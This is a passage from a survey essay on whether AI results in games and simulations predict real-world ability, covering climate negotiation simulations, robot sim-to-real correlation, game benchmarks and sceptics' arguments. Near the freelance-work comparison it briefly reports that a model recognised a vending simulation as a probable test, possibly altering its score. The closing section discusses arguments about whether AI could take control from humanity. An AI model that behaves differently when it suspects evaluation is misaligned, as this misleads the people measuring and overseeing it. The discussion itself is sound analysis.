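Moderate penalties reduced peak warming by less than 0.1°C but raised the total reward above the level under the equal-effort rule. That rule was evidently not the best plan, so beating it does not prove that the agents found the best one. High penalties made countries cautious about making promises, and in at least one run they accepted no proposals. Three runs per setting are too few to estimate how often this happens.

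### Companies, investors and three human players

The agents in RICE-N and the CICERO-based game learn to maximise a reward, and neither project compares them with people. InvestESG, a simulation of companies and investors, has been used for a small comparison with people. Companies in the simulation decide how much of their capital to spend on slowing climate change. Spending lowers the risk of disasters that hurt every company and raises the spender's public sustainability score, which may attract investors.

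*Evaluating LLM Agents as Human Simulators in Climate Social Dilemmas* (2026) compared four kinds of decision-maker in a version with ten steps of ten years each:

- Language models, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, played the companies and investors.
- Reinforcement-learning agents played the same roles, each maximising its own reward.
- A central planner, also trained by reinforcement learning, controlled all the companies' capital and maximised total profit.
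- Three people played the companies in a single trial.

The language models spent far more on climate protection than the self-interested learning agents did, and also more than the planner. They were instructed to maximise their company's long-term growth, so by that measure they overspent. Giving them a table of costs and benefits reduced their spending, which suggests that they overspent partly because of poor arithmetic. Removing all mention of climate from the instructions also reduced their spending, although the payoffs were unchanged. The climate wording had therefore influenced the models, even though the original instructions explicitly forbade them to use prior knowledge.

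"Overspending" here again depends on the designers' assumptions. According to the models' instructions, every company's capital grew by 260% in each ten-year step, before losses and spending. Taken literally, that is nearly 14% a year for a century. Slower growth or costlier disasters would change how much a profit-maximising planner should spend.

The people also spent heavily, and their choices were closer to the language models' than to the learning agents'. This similarity is the study's evidence that language models behave as people do, and it is very weak. One trial cannot show how much people differ, and the three participants were highly educated. They also faced investors whose behaviour came from a recording of a language-model game. Evidence that people and models overspent for the same reason would be stronger, since a person might overspend out of concern for others and a model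 because it miscalculated.

When the companies in InvestESG were allowed to talk, they agreed to keep their spending low so that none of them had to compete for investors by protecting the climate. In GovSim, by contrast, conversation had helped agents preserve a shared resource. One InvestESG company proposed that they all spend nothing, and more than half of the companies' negotiation went into building alliances. The InvestESG study describes the lower spending in one place as closer to the planner's level and in another as approaching that of the self-interested agents.

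The researchers also gave ten investor agents different motives, in proportions taken from a survey of more than 2,000 real investors. Agents told that they cared about ethics held more sustainable portfolios than agents told that they saw no reason to invest sustainably. That matches the order among real investors, but it mostly shows that the models followed their instructions.

### Negotiation games from role-play documents

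Another way to make a simulation more realistic is to take the players' goals from documents that people wrote. *A Benchmark for Multi-Party Negotiation Games from Real Negotiation Data* (Benac, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses position papers from an exercise in which participants played countries at a climate negotiation. A language model extracted what each party wanted and wanted to avoid, and turned the papers into five games.

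In these games, each player has a list of possible commitments, which are permanent once made. Players take turns choosing a partner and offering a deal, which the partner accepts or rejects. Payoffs depend on which goals the commitments achieve by the end. Some goals give partial credit, so making two of three required commitments earns two-thirds of the value, while others give no credit unless every required commitment is made.

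The difficulty is estimating what a half-finished agreement is worth. Benac and colleagues tested three simple methods for doing this. The first counts only the goals achieved so far. The second, an optimistic method, assumes that good outcomes will happen anyway, so it avoids commitments that might contribute to bad ones. The third, a pessimistic method, assumes that opponents will carry out credible threats, so it favors securing benefits early.

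On the five climate games, the pessimistic method raised the players' combined payoff by 26.6 points compared with no negotiation. The method that counted only current goals raised it by 18.9, and the optimistic method lowered it by 82.7. The standard errors were about 10, 8 and 51, so the order of the top two is uncertain. But in artificial games where most goals were harmful to the players, the optimistic method usually did best. A program that seemed skilled at negotiating might therefore just suit the mix of goals in the test.

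Benac and colleagues also tried PPO, the learning method used to train the agents in Zhang and colleagues' 2022 RICE-N experiment and in the October 2026 game. In large artificial games, PPO did 46 points worse on average than no negotiation, with a standard error of 26. Rewards came only at the end of those games, which makes learning harder. The result suggests that a trained agent is not necessarily a good optimiser.

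The documents make the goals more lifelike, but the negotiations remain artificial because everyone knows everyone else's goals and nobody can break a promise. Benac and colleagues treat the documents as realistic role-play material, not as the policies of real states. Their scores measure how well the programs play the resulting games. The researchers did not compare the programs' deals with those the participants reached.

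### Varied negotiations with the same ending

A simulation can look realistic and still produce unrealistic results. *Diversity Without Fidelity* (Andric, 2026) distinguishes a solver, which looks for the best move, from a sampler, which should reproduce the range of things people might plausibly do. A good sampler sometimes concedes late, accepts a mediocre deal or fails to reach an agreement.

Andric's scenarios concern financial trading rules and emergency electricity cuts, not climate, but they are structured like a policy negotiation. Five agents bargain for up to 15 turns, and an authority decides whatever remains unresolved. Without structured notes, language models failed to agree in 314 of 315 runs, and turning on their reasoning modes did not help.

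Reasoning made some failures look more realistic. In the electricity scenario, all 15 negotiations using DeepSeek V3.2 with reasoning ended without agreement, but the model made varied moves, softened its positions in 93% of runs and followed a different path each time. A researcher who checked only for variety would have accepted these runs as realistic. Full consensus occurs in roughly a third of comparable US negotiations over regulations. At that rate, the chance of 15 consecutive failures would be about 0.2%, or (⅔)¹⁵.

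Agreement was possible even though holding out may be sensible when an authority will settle the matter at no cost to the players. Simple scripted agents that conceded more as the deadline approached agreed in 14 of 15 runs under the same rules. Language models agreed in 141 of 180 runs when they kept their own notes on concessions and open issues. Giving them similar information ready-made did not help.

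The note-taking models could reach agreement, but their behaviour was not necessarily realistic either. Most of their runs ended in compromise, and for some models nearly all did, which is also unlike the human record. Changing the notes could therefore turn a forecast of near-certain failure into one of near-certain success. Andric did not run matched negotiations with people, so the study can identify implausible behaviour but not show what realistic behaviour would be.

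### From simulated agreements to real advice

None of these studies tested its advice on real governments. Zhang and colleagues hoped their competition would lead to recommendations for policymakers, and the lay summary of *AI for Global Climate Cooperation* describes RICE-N as a more realistic way to explore negotiation strategies. The direct evidence is that certain rules for fictitious regions reduced simulated warming under one set of assumptions.

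The October 2026 paper describes its game as a proof of concept that supports qualitative statements about how agreements work, not predictions about countries. Even the qualitative lesson that penalties should be moderate is hard to apply, because the Paris Agreement relies on transparency, reputation and reciprocity and has no central penalty for negotiators to adjust. The game's countries are also identical, while differences in income and bargaining power dominate real talks.

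Advice to form a climate club may also overlook the effects on poorer countries. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* cites a warning in the 2025 RICE-N paper that a uniform border tariff can act as a carbon tax on developing regions unless richer ones share money or technology. An agreement could therefore score well on global temperature and output but include terms that poorer countries would reject.

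Researchers could test such advice more rigorously without waiting decades. The survey describes how Hinterlang and Taenzer (2024) trained a program to set interest rates in one model of the US economy, then tried its rules in eleven others. Inflation and output varied less than under standard rules. Climate researchers could do the same with an agreement that works in RICE-N, trying it with a steeper damage curve, a model of several gases and players who can break promises. If it still worked, it would be less likely to depend on a quirk of one simulator. But the models might share a mistaken assumption, such as treating a region as a single decision-maker with no elections or changes of government.

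## Testing whether game results hold outside games

Even an agreement that worked in several climate models would have been tested only in simulation. To learn whether game results hold elsewhere, researchers have to measure the same AI systems inside and outside the game and compare the scores. Robotics researchers have the most practice at this, because they can move a control program from a simulated robot to a real one. Studies of language models are newer and mostly compare game scores with scores on other tests.

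### Four checks on what a game measures

Researchers use several checks to build a case that a test measures what it should (its construct validity), because no single number can establish this. For example, they might want to know whether a simulated shop measures commercial sense.

- Coverage: the game should demand the main parts of the ability. A shop without staff or rivals leaves out much of commerce.
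- Agreement with other measures of the same ability: models that earn a lot in the shop should also do well in a different business game.
- Disagreement with measures of something else: if earnings follow spelling scores as closely as they follow results in other business games, they probably reflect general strength.
- Prediction of real outcomes: models that earn more in the simulation should earn more in real shops.

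Agreement is the easiest check to run because it needs only two sets of test scores. It is also easy to pass, since stronger models do better at almost everything. Prediction is the most directly relevant to premise 3, that the ability works the same way outside the game.

These checks usually rely on correlations, which run from −1 to 1. A Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. A Spearman, or rank, correlation measures only how closely their rank orders agree. If five systems finish in the same order in both settings, their rank correlation is 1, and swapping two adjacent systems in one of the orders lowers it to 0.9.

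### Which kind of resemblance matters

A simulation can resemble reality in three ways. It has fidelity of appearance if it looks real, fidelity of cause and effect if actions have realistic consequences, and fidelity of decisions if the player faces the same choices, with the same information, as someone doing the real task. A shop described in plain text lacks fidelity of appearance but can still have the other two. If a 3D shop looks realistic but its customers pay any price, it has only fidelity of appearance.

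A simulator can look realistic and still be a poor predictor of real-world performance. In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) made a 3D scan of a laboratory, then tested nine navigation programs in a photorealistic simulation of the room and on a real robot in the room itself. With the simulator settings from a 2019 competition, the correlation between simulated and real success rates was only 0.18.

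The simulator's main fault was that a robot that hit a wall slid along it, while the real robot stopped. Some programs had learned to take shortcuts by sliding around obstacles. When the researchers tuned the simulator's settings, the correlation rose to 0.844. For a score that also rewards short routes, it rose from 0.603 to 0.875. By that score, the simulator had put nine of the 36 possible pairs of the nine programs in the wrong order before tuning, and five afterwards.

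Kadian and colleagues concluded that researchers should judge a simulator mainly by how well it predicts real performance, not by how realistic it looks. But they chose the settings that gave the best correlation for these nine programs, so the result needs to be checked on new ones. Even without that problem, the sample of nine programs is so small that the 95% confidence interval for the 0.844 correlation runs from about 0.41 to 0.97.

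*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compares three simulators on nine tabletop tasks, such as putting a banana in a box. Five programs that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements made 11,800 simulated attempts and 1,115 real ones. The researchers changed the lighting or image quality, the positions of objects, the wording of instructions, or the objects themselves. The table shows the rank correlation between simulated and real performance after each kind of change.

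| Simulator | Image | Layout | Wording | New objects | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-Arena | 0.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.575 |
| SIMPLER | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.2 | Not tested | 0.400 |
| REALM | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.700 |

VLA-Arena predicted the programs' real-world ranking perfectly when the wording changed, but had no predictive value when the image changed. With only five programs, a correlation of 0.7 or higher would occur by chance about 12% of the time, so the individual correlations are rough estimates.

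Superficial resemblance mattered little in this study. Replacing REALM's banana with corn, a carrot and other objects changed the programs' success rates but not their ranking. The researchers still concluded that a simulator's overall visual and physical realism is important. They also held that a good simulator makes programs fail for the same reasons they fail in reality. Real robots struggled most with new objects, then with new layouts. REALM reproduced that pattern, but in VLA-Arena new layouts caused more trouble than new objects.

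### Tuning the match between simulation and reality

Kadian and colleagues improved the match by changing the simulator. In the 2026 comparison, the programs instead got a little practice in REALM before being tested there, which raised the average rank correlation from 0.700 to 0.875. Ten demonstrations per task worked best. With twenty, the weaknesses the programs showed in REALM matched their real-world weaknesses less well than with no practice, probably because the programs had adapted too closely to the simulator.

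A similar trade-off could arise when language models play games. A model that has never used a game's controls may lose for reasons unrelated to strategy, so some practice could make its score more informative, but extensive practice could teach it tricks that work only in that game.

A rank correlation also treats all ranking mistakes alike. Suppose three programs succeed in 80%, 50% and 48% of real attempts. One simulator swaps the top two, and another swaps the bottom two. Both simulators' rankings have a correlation of 0.5 with the real ranking, but only the swap at the top could lead a developer to choose a program that is 30 percentage points worse.

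*Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (2024), which introduced SIMPLER, proposes a measure that accounts for this. For each program, the measure takes the largest gap in real performance among the wrongly ordered pairs that include it, then averages those gaps across all programs. In the example, swapping the top two gives (30 + 30 + 0)/3 = 20 points, while swapping the bottom two gives (0 + 2 + 2)/3 ≈ 1.3 points.

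Some simulators predict real-world results on particular tasks very well. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) reports a Pearson correlation of 0.96 and a rank correlation of 0.98 between simulated results and results from 752 real trials of picking up objects. Correlations for opening and closing things were also positive, but they were based on fewer real trials and had larger margins of error.

Simulated and real results can correlate highly across programs even when the simulator is badly wrong about one of them. *AutoEval* (2025) found that a program called Open-π₀ did very badly at putting an eggplant in a sink in the SIMPLER simulator but usually succeeded on a real robot, so a developer who trusted the simulator would have rejected a good program.

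*H2RBench* (2026) calculates its correlations over 16 combinations of four methods and four tasks, because four methods are too few for a stable ranking on any one task. Pooling the tasks gives more data, but it can raise the correlation simply because some tasks are easy in both settings. A simulator could then score well without showing which method is better at a given task, so *H2RBench* also reports ranking errors within each task.

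Such tests are easier in robotics, because the simulated and real robots attempt the same task. Stratego and a business negotiation differ much more, and nobody can measure the difference by running the same program in both.

### Game puzzles and real images

*Game2Real-Bench* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models that can read images on 1,000 game puzzles and 400 questions about the real world. The researchers matched the two sets by the reasoning required, not by appearance. Both cover fine-grained perception, spatial reasoning, reasoning with constraints, and sequential planning. In one game, the model must work out which face of a cube ends up on top after a series of rolls. Some of the real-world questions show stages of furniture assembly.

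Models that did well on the games usually did well on the real images, with Pearson and rank correlations of 0.935. This is good evidence that the two tests agree across a wide range of models. It isn't evidence about real outcomes, because the models answered questions about photographs and videos and did not assemble any furniture. For the games, too, they answered questions about pictures instead of playing full games.

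Differences in the models' general strength could produce much of the correlation. The models range from small ones with 2 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, to leading commercial systems such as GPT-5.6-Sol. Size alone does not explain the result. Among the six open models with 27 to 35 billion parameters, the correlation recalculated from the published scores is about 0.97. But those six differ greatly in strength, with game scores from 16% to 50%.

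Among the seven models with the best game scores, the correlation falls to about 0.66. Some fall is inevitable when the models are more alike, and seven models are too few for a precise estimate. Even so, someone choosing between leading models should not assume that the 0.935 correlation holds among those models.

The scores by capability can help check whether each kind of game measures something distinct. The table's rows are capabilities tested on real images, and its columns are capabilities tested with games. The figures are Pearson correlations across all 25 models, recalculated from the published scores.

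| Real images | Game perception | Game spatial reasoning | Game constraints | Game planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Spatial reasoning | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Constraints | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Planning | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.91 |

If the games measured four separate abilities, each row's highest figure would be in the matching column. This holds for constraints and planning, but planning games predict real perception better than perception games do, and real spatial reasoning better than spatial games do. The differences within a row are small for a sample of 25 models. The high figures throughout the table suggest that most of the agreement comes from the models' general strength.

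On fine-grained perception, GPT-5.6-Sol scores higher than Qwen3.8-27B in the games (53.9% to 37.6%) but lower on real images (57.0% to 67.0%), so anyone choosing between them by game score would have picked the model that did worse on real images. That ten-point gap could still be due to chance, because there are only about 100 real-image questions per capability. Across all four capabilities, GPT-5.6-Sol leads by about 24 points in the games but by only about one point on real images.

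Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a correlation between scores does not show that models solve both kinds of problem in the same way. Their game questions separate strong models from weak ones more clearly than the real images do, which makes them useful for tracking progress. But a larger gap between models in a game does not necessarily mean a larger gap elsewhere.

### Comparing games with established tests

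Hu and colleagues checked whether AI models' scores on their video games correlated with scores on 20 established tests. Models that did well at Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, also tended to do well in mathematics and programming. Those that did well at *Ace Attorney*, a text-heavy courtroom game, tended to do well on a language test. These patterns make sense if each game draws on a different mix of abilities.

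The evidence for correlations between game and test results is weak because the comparison includes only eight models. With eight models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.74, positive or negative, to be unlikely to occur by chance. The researchers compared five games with 20 tests. Even if the games and tests were unrelated, about five of the 100 pairs would pass that threshold.

They also tried to predict how the models ranked in each game from results in five fields, including mathematics and coding. The predictions correlated with the actual rankings at 0.93 for Sokoban but only 0.25 for the number puzzle 2048. Their formula had six adjustable numbers and was fitted to only eight models. A formula that flexible can fit eight results closely without predicting the results of new models, and the researchers did not report testing it on any.

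The data may also contain an error. In the published table of ranks, GPT-4o is first on a competition mathematics test and o3, a much stronger reasoning model, is seventh of eight. Someone probably mislabelled the columns. If the calculations used the same labels, the reported links between games and other tests could be wrong.

In one check, the researchers found that models that could reproduce more of the published script of *Ace Attorney* also tended to do better at the game, a sign of contamination. This relationship disappeared after they changed names and wording and required more explicit reasoning.

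### When opponents' mistakes decide the ranking

A competition can fail to measure strategy even when every player faces the same rules. *MINDGAMES* (2026) describes a contest in which 76 teams entered 944 language-model agents in four games meant to test social and strategic reasoning. The agents had to write each move in a format the software could read. The table shows how often games in the final stage included an invalid move.

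| Game | What players do | Games with an error |
|---|---|---|
| Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma | Cooperate with or betray two others | 0% |
| Colonel Blotto | Divide troops between battlefields | 8.5% |
| Codenames | Give and interpret one-word clues | 38.6% |
| Secret Mafia | Find hidden enemies by discussion and voting | 50.3% |

The zero for the Prisoner's Dilemma is partly due to the software, which replaced any invalid move with "cooperate". In Codenames, an illegal clue ended the game at once, and 34 of the top-ranked small model's 69 games ended because an opponent gave one. Its record in those games is weak evidence of whether it could give good clues itself.

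The problem was worse in Secret Mafia, where the leading small model made errors in only 4 of its 130 games but its opponents made errors in 129. In 61 games, an opponent's error was serious enough to count as a forfeit. Games that ended early lasted fewer than three turns on average, instead of the usual 8 to 12, so there was little time for deception or deduction. *MINDGAMES* concludes that the Secret Mafia rankings mainly reward surviving other agents' mistakes.

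Following rules is also useful outside games, since an office agent that writes unreadable instructions does its job poorly. The ranking therefore measured something real, but it did not mainly measure the social reasoning that the game was chosen to test. *MINDGAMES* proposes treating a contest's ranking as a measure of robustness to opponents' failures if more than about 30% of games contain errors and games that end early typically last less than half the expected length.

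The organisers also released a fixed set of strong opponents that seldom make serious errors, so that future agents can play more informative games. This addresses the opponents' mistakes but not coverage. One Colonel Blotto entry, a network with only 6.8 million parameters, was trained with language models as teachers but did not use them during play. It won 78.4% of its games, so an agent evidently doesn't need broad social understanding to do well at Colonel Blotto.

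### Training on games is a different test

A simulator can be a predictor of real performance or a teacher, a distinction that *Perspectives on Sim2Real Transfer for Robotics* (2020) attributes to Paull and colleagues. The studies so far in this section use games as predictors. Others use them as teachers, training a model on games and checking whether it improves at something else.

*Play to Generalize* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on two simple games. In Snake, the model guides a snake towards apples while avoiding another snake. In Rotation, it judges how far an object has turned between two pictures. The training contained no worked mathematics problems, but the model's average score on three visual mathematics tests rose from 47.7% to 50.6%. Its geometry average rose from 44.8% to 57.1%, and its average on arithmetic about scenes of 3D shapes rose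 from 54.9% to 81.7%.

To check that the model had learned from the game itself, the researchers repeated the Snake training with random moves marked as correct. The model then averaged 49.4% across the three groups of tests, almost the same as the untrained model's 49.1%. With the right moves marked, it averaged 62.3%, which is strong evidence that the content of the training mattered.

Some of the improvement came from mathematical hints in the Snake prompts, such as advice to calculate the distance to the nearest apple. Without these hints, the average was 59.5%. The large gain on 3D shapes is also less unusual than it seems, because six models that other researchers trained from the same starting model, mostly on mathematics or visual reasoning, scored between 65.1% and 83.4% on those tests.

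In *Game-RL*, Tong, Tang and colleagues (2025) used a wider variety of games and found smaller gains. They trained four models on 5,000 questions about games and tested them on seven general sets of visual questions. The models' average scores rose by 1.04 to 2.33 percentage points. In a separate comparison, training on the game questions raised one model's average by 2.37 points, while training on 8,000 mathematics questions raised it by 2.87 and training on a mixture of the two raised it by 3.29.

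Hu and colleagues obtained more mixed results after training a language model on small Sokoban puzzles.

| Test | Before training (%) | After training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, 6×6 board | 11.3 | 24.2 |
| Stacking blocks, shown as a table | 9.0 | 29.5 |
| Stacking blocks, described in words | 64.7 | 64.1 |
| Simulated online shopping | 7.0 | 19.1 |
| School mathematics | 89.5 | 89.0 |
| Database queries | 25.0 | 17.5 |

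The shopping result, which suggests that the training has practical use, depends heavily on the prompt. In the main experiment, the prompt told the model to write out its thinking in a set format. Without that instruction, the untrained model already scored 37.9%, and Sokoban training raised this only to between 41.8% and 43.8%. Part of the gain in the main experiment may therefore come from learning to handle the format. Hu and colleagues acknowledge this but point out that, on the block-stacking tables, the trained model beat the untrained one under either prompt.

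Seeing one solved game question can improve or worsen a model's answers to real-world questions. Liu and colleagues showed four models a randomly chosen game question with its answer before each real-world question. Scores for reasoning with constraints rose by 4.9 points on average, but scores for fine-grained perception fell by 4.9, and overall scores fell by 1.3.

All these experiments test transfer, which means applying a skill learned in one setting to another. They can show that practising a game causes improvement elsewhere, which a correlation cannot, but they do not show that a high score in the game reliably indicates ability elsewhere.

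Training a model on a game can make its score on that game a misleading measure of general reasoning. A small model that Xie and colleagues trained on Snake beat Gemini 2.5 Pro in eight of ten games. On MMMU, a set of college-level questions with images, it scored 58.0%, while Tong and colleagues list 79.7% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Using Snake to compare the two models' general reasoning would therefore have favoured the weaker one, even though training on Snake had improved its reasoning.

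### Paid freelance work

The *Remote Labor Index*, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, is among the AI tests closest to a real outcome. It gives AI agents real paid freelance projects and measures how often their work is judged at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at the time succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

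Scores in games rose over roughly the same period. On ARC-AGI-3, the best result went from 0.5% in March 2026 to 100% in November. Both rises fit the view that games reveal useful abilities, but almost every measure of AI rose that year. Two measures can rise together even if neither helps predict which of two current models will do better work.

Comparing models from about the same time is more informative. Anthropic's table gives both GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 about 21% on the index. The game results are in earlier sections.

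| Model | Freelance projects | ARC-AGI-3 | Vending-Bench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 97.7% | 12th place |
| GPT-6 Astra | About 21% | 99.9% | $15,515 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | About 21% | No score given | $9,235 |

Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded at about twice as many freelance projects as GPT-6 Astra, but their results on ARC-AGI-3 and Vending-Bench 2 would not have led readers to expect this. Both models score close to the maximum on ARC-AGI-3, so it can no longer separate them. On Vending-Bench 2, GPT-6 Astra scores higher than Claude Fable 5.2. It also scores well above Claude Opus 5.5 there, although those two models did equally well on freelance work.

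Three models are far too few to show that the games have no predictive value. Claude Fable 5.2 also identified the vending simulation as a possible test, which may have lowered its score there. A better study would test whether the game scores of at least twenty models of similar age predict success on freelance projects more accurately than a general index of AI ability alone. If the games added nothing, their correlation with real work would reflect only general ability.

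Freelance projects also suit some claims better than others. They involve producing a piece of work for a client, so they can test claims about planning and carrying out a long task, but they provide much less evidence about bargaining with rivals or keeping a business running for a year.

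## Why sceptics accept or reject the evidence

Most sceptics accept that Deep Blue beat Kasparov and that GPT-6 Astra solved almost all of its ARC-AGI-3 games, but they dispute what these results show about other abilities or future AI. Some of their objections apply only to special-purpose systems, while others would apply even to a machine that could beat everyone at every game.

### Whether a win is a first step

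Researchers have often called success at a narrow task a first step towards general intelligence. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel named this the first-step fallacy, and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus criticised it for decades. Dreyfus argued in *A History of First Step Fallacies* (2012) that this reasoning assumes the last step will succeed too. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

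In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Mitchell (2021) applies the argument to newer systems, including Deep Blue and the language model GPT-3, which admirers also called steps towards something larger. Like Dreyfus, she thinks the unexpected obstacle is common sense. She also warns against judging a game's difficulty by how hard people find it. DeepMind's researchers called Go one of the most challenging domains, but charades, which children play, requires acting, language and a sense of what others are thinking, and was far beyond any AI in 2021.

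She also warns about misleading names. The computer scientist Drew McDermott advised programmers who had labelled part of a program "UNDERSTAND" to rename it "G0034" and see whether they could convince anyone that it understood anything. The same exercise works for games. If a test called "strategic reasoning" were renamed "G0034", a high score would no longer sound like proof of strategic reasoning, and the tester would still have to show that the test measures it.

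*The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate* (2018) recounts that Dreyfus, in his early critique, saw signs of stagnation in game playing, translation, pattern recognition and problem solving. He concluded that digital computers could handle some kinds of intelligent activity, such as checkers, but not others, such as chess. Seymour Papert, a mathematician and AI researcher at MIT, replied fiercely in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), arguing that the two games differed only in degree. Checkers has about 7 legal moves per turn and chess about 30, so looking six turns ahead means examining about 118,000 sequences in checkers and 729 million in chess, a gap that a faster computer can close.

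Papert also accused Dreyfus of treating one program's failure as proof that no program could succeed, without asking what a machine with a million times the capacity might do. Even if a limit existed, knowing that would not help researchers until somebody said where it was.

Papert turned out to be right about chess, but the Dreyfus brothers also gained some support, because chess programs improved for thirty years without becoming good at anything else. The monkey comparison fits general-purpose models less well, because recent ones have improved at unfamiliar puzzles, long card games and paid freelance work at the same time. Their progress could still stop short of general intelligence. Mitchell's warning about difficulty has also held up, since GPT-6 Astra mastered unfamiliar puzzles but, in Swerdlow's judgement, would have lost to a human beginner at StarCraft.

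### Skill and the speed of learning

François Chollet of the ARC Prize objects to using skill as a measure of intelligence at all. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that developers can buy almost any level of skill at a fixed task with enough built-in knowledge or practice. He defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. Much simplified, his measure is

Efficiency = difficulty of what the system had to work out/(prior knowledge + experience)

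Suppose two players reach the same level at the same game, and each starts with 10 units of relevant knowledge. The first needs 10 units of experience and the second needs 9,990. Counting knowledge and experience together, the first has used 20 units and the second 10,000, so the first is 500 times as efficient. AlphaZero's 44 million practice games of chess would count heavily against it on this measure, however well it played afterwards.

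One reply is that efficiency matters only for some claims. A hospital that wants a program to read scans cares about the program's error rate, not how many scans it was trained on. Chollet's distinction does matter for claims of versatility. But in 2026, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on most ARC-AGI-3 levels, which is evidence against the view that AI cannot learn quickly.

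A sceptic can still object that ARC-AGI-3 counts actions within a game, while Chollet's definition also accounts for what a system knew beforehand, which might include thousands of similar puzzles. People bring prior knowledge too, from childhood and evolution, and there is no agreed unit for comparing it with a language model's training. The result therefore shows that a model can learn a new puzzle quickly, but not how much preparation made this possible.

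### Stable rules and a changing world

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer is concerned more with where people use a system than with how it learned. His stable-world principle, set out in *How to Stay Smart in a Smart World* (2022), is that complex algorithms do best when a situation is well defined, changes little and supplies plenty of data. Chess has the same rules every year, whereas a company's customers may change. One of his examples is Google Flu Trends, which estimated the spread of flu from internet searches. Gigerenzer and his colleagues found that they could make better predictions with a very simple rule, which assumed the most recent reported level would continue.

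Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, similarly calls games "a very, very unusual thing" in Mind Matters (2021), which notes that chess and Go players can see every piece. Ataraxos's victory at Stratego weakens the part of this objection about hidden information, but not the part about stable rules, because Stratego's rules never change either.

Business simulations come closer to testing Gigerenzer's principle. GPT-4o coped badly with sudden shocks and was dismissed early from the virtual car company, as the principle would predict. GPT-6 Astra later made a good profit in Vending-Bench 2 even though suppliers went bankrupt without warning, so newer models can handle some surprises. But the simulated customers still follow a formula. A more direct test would change the formula halfway through a run and measure how much profit a model, a group of people and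 a simple pricing rule each lost. The test would need the simple rule because Gigerenzer's principle does not imply that people would do better than the model, and all three might do badly.

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue that human intelligence belongs to a complex system, the brain and body, whose parts interact in new ways as circumstances change. Past data cannot capture behaviour that has not yet appeared, so in their view mathematics cannot model such a system adequately. Computers can only run mathematical models, so no computer can have general intelligence like a person's. Wins at chess or Go do not count against this argument, because the rules of those games create closed systems that mathematics describes completely.

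The best reply to the objection that brains are hard to copy is that a machine may not need to model the brain to do what people do. Deep Blue beat Kasparov without a model of his brain. *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), from AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, acknowledges that brains are hard to copy. Biologists have known the connections between the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* since 1986, but by 2023 nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the worm. AI Impacts adds, however, that an AI could transform society without being completely general.

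Recent models have done useful work for people without any such simulation, including some of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. Landgrebe and Smith could correctly answer that even the best model still fails at most of those projects. But an argument that rules out only complete generality is compatible with nearly any particular success, so it is little help in predicting what the next model can do.

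### Planning in an unpredictable world

The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman expect AI to surpass people in fields such as software engineering and parts of science. But in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, they doubt that it will gain much from the deep, long-term strategy that people associate with chess. They wrote the essay to question whether AI could take control from humanity, but their argument also challenges the boldest claim based on games, that future AI will outperform people in real strategic affairs.

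1. The further ahead anyone tries to predict a complex system, the less a sophisticated forecast improves on a simple rule of thumb.
2. Extra intelligence is therefore worth less in long-term strategy than in medium-term work such as engineering.
3. People will have AI tools for that medium-term work, and can check a finished program or bridge design on its own merits.
4. An AI with its own long-term strategy would therefore compete against people who also have powerful AI, and might have little advantage over them.

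Pinball quickly becomes unpredictable because uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold with every bounce. If a player knew the starting position to within the width of an atom, about 10⁻¹⁰ metres, the uncertainty after 12 bounces would be about 2.4 centimetres (5¹² × 10⁻¹⁰ metres). AI Impacts' *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* therefore argues that no intelligence could predict the ball's path beyond about 12 bounces. Measuring the starting position ten times as precisely would add fewer than two bounces, since log 10/log 5 ≈ 1.4.

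A commenter on *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* objected that good players still get enormous scores, by keeping the ball under control instead of predicting a long series of bounces. Similarly, detailed weather forecasts become worse than historical averages after about ten days, according to AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, but a farmer can look at a new forecast every morning. A manager who cannot predict next year's sales can still respond to this week's, and an AI might respond faster or more sensibly than a person. *Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* accepts that chaos limits an AI's plans but denies that it would prevent the AI from outsmarting people.

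Barak and Edelman also cite Swedish army tests, in which the heads of companies with at least 250 employees had scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average. Doctors had scored 1.2 above average but earned a third as much. If fast information processing were the key to leadership, they would expect leaders to score in the top 0.1%. But boards may also choose people for charisma or connections, and differences among humans are a poor guide to a system far outside the human range. AI Impacts concludes that the argument is a reason to expect AI's advantage to be smaller, but not close to zero.

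Longer tasks can also be harder to train on. If a system receives a reward only at the end of a task, and each step has a 1% chance of leading to a dead end, it will reach the end of a 100-step task 37% of the time but a 1,000-step task only 0.004% of the time, leaving it almost no successes to learn from. AlphaZero faced a milder version of this problem because it could return to any position and try a different move, which nobody can do in a real negotiation.

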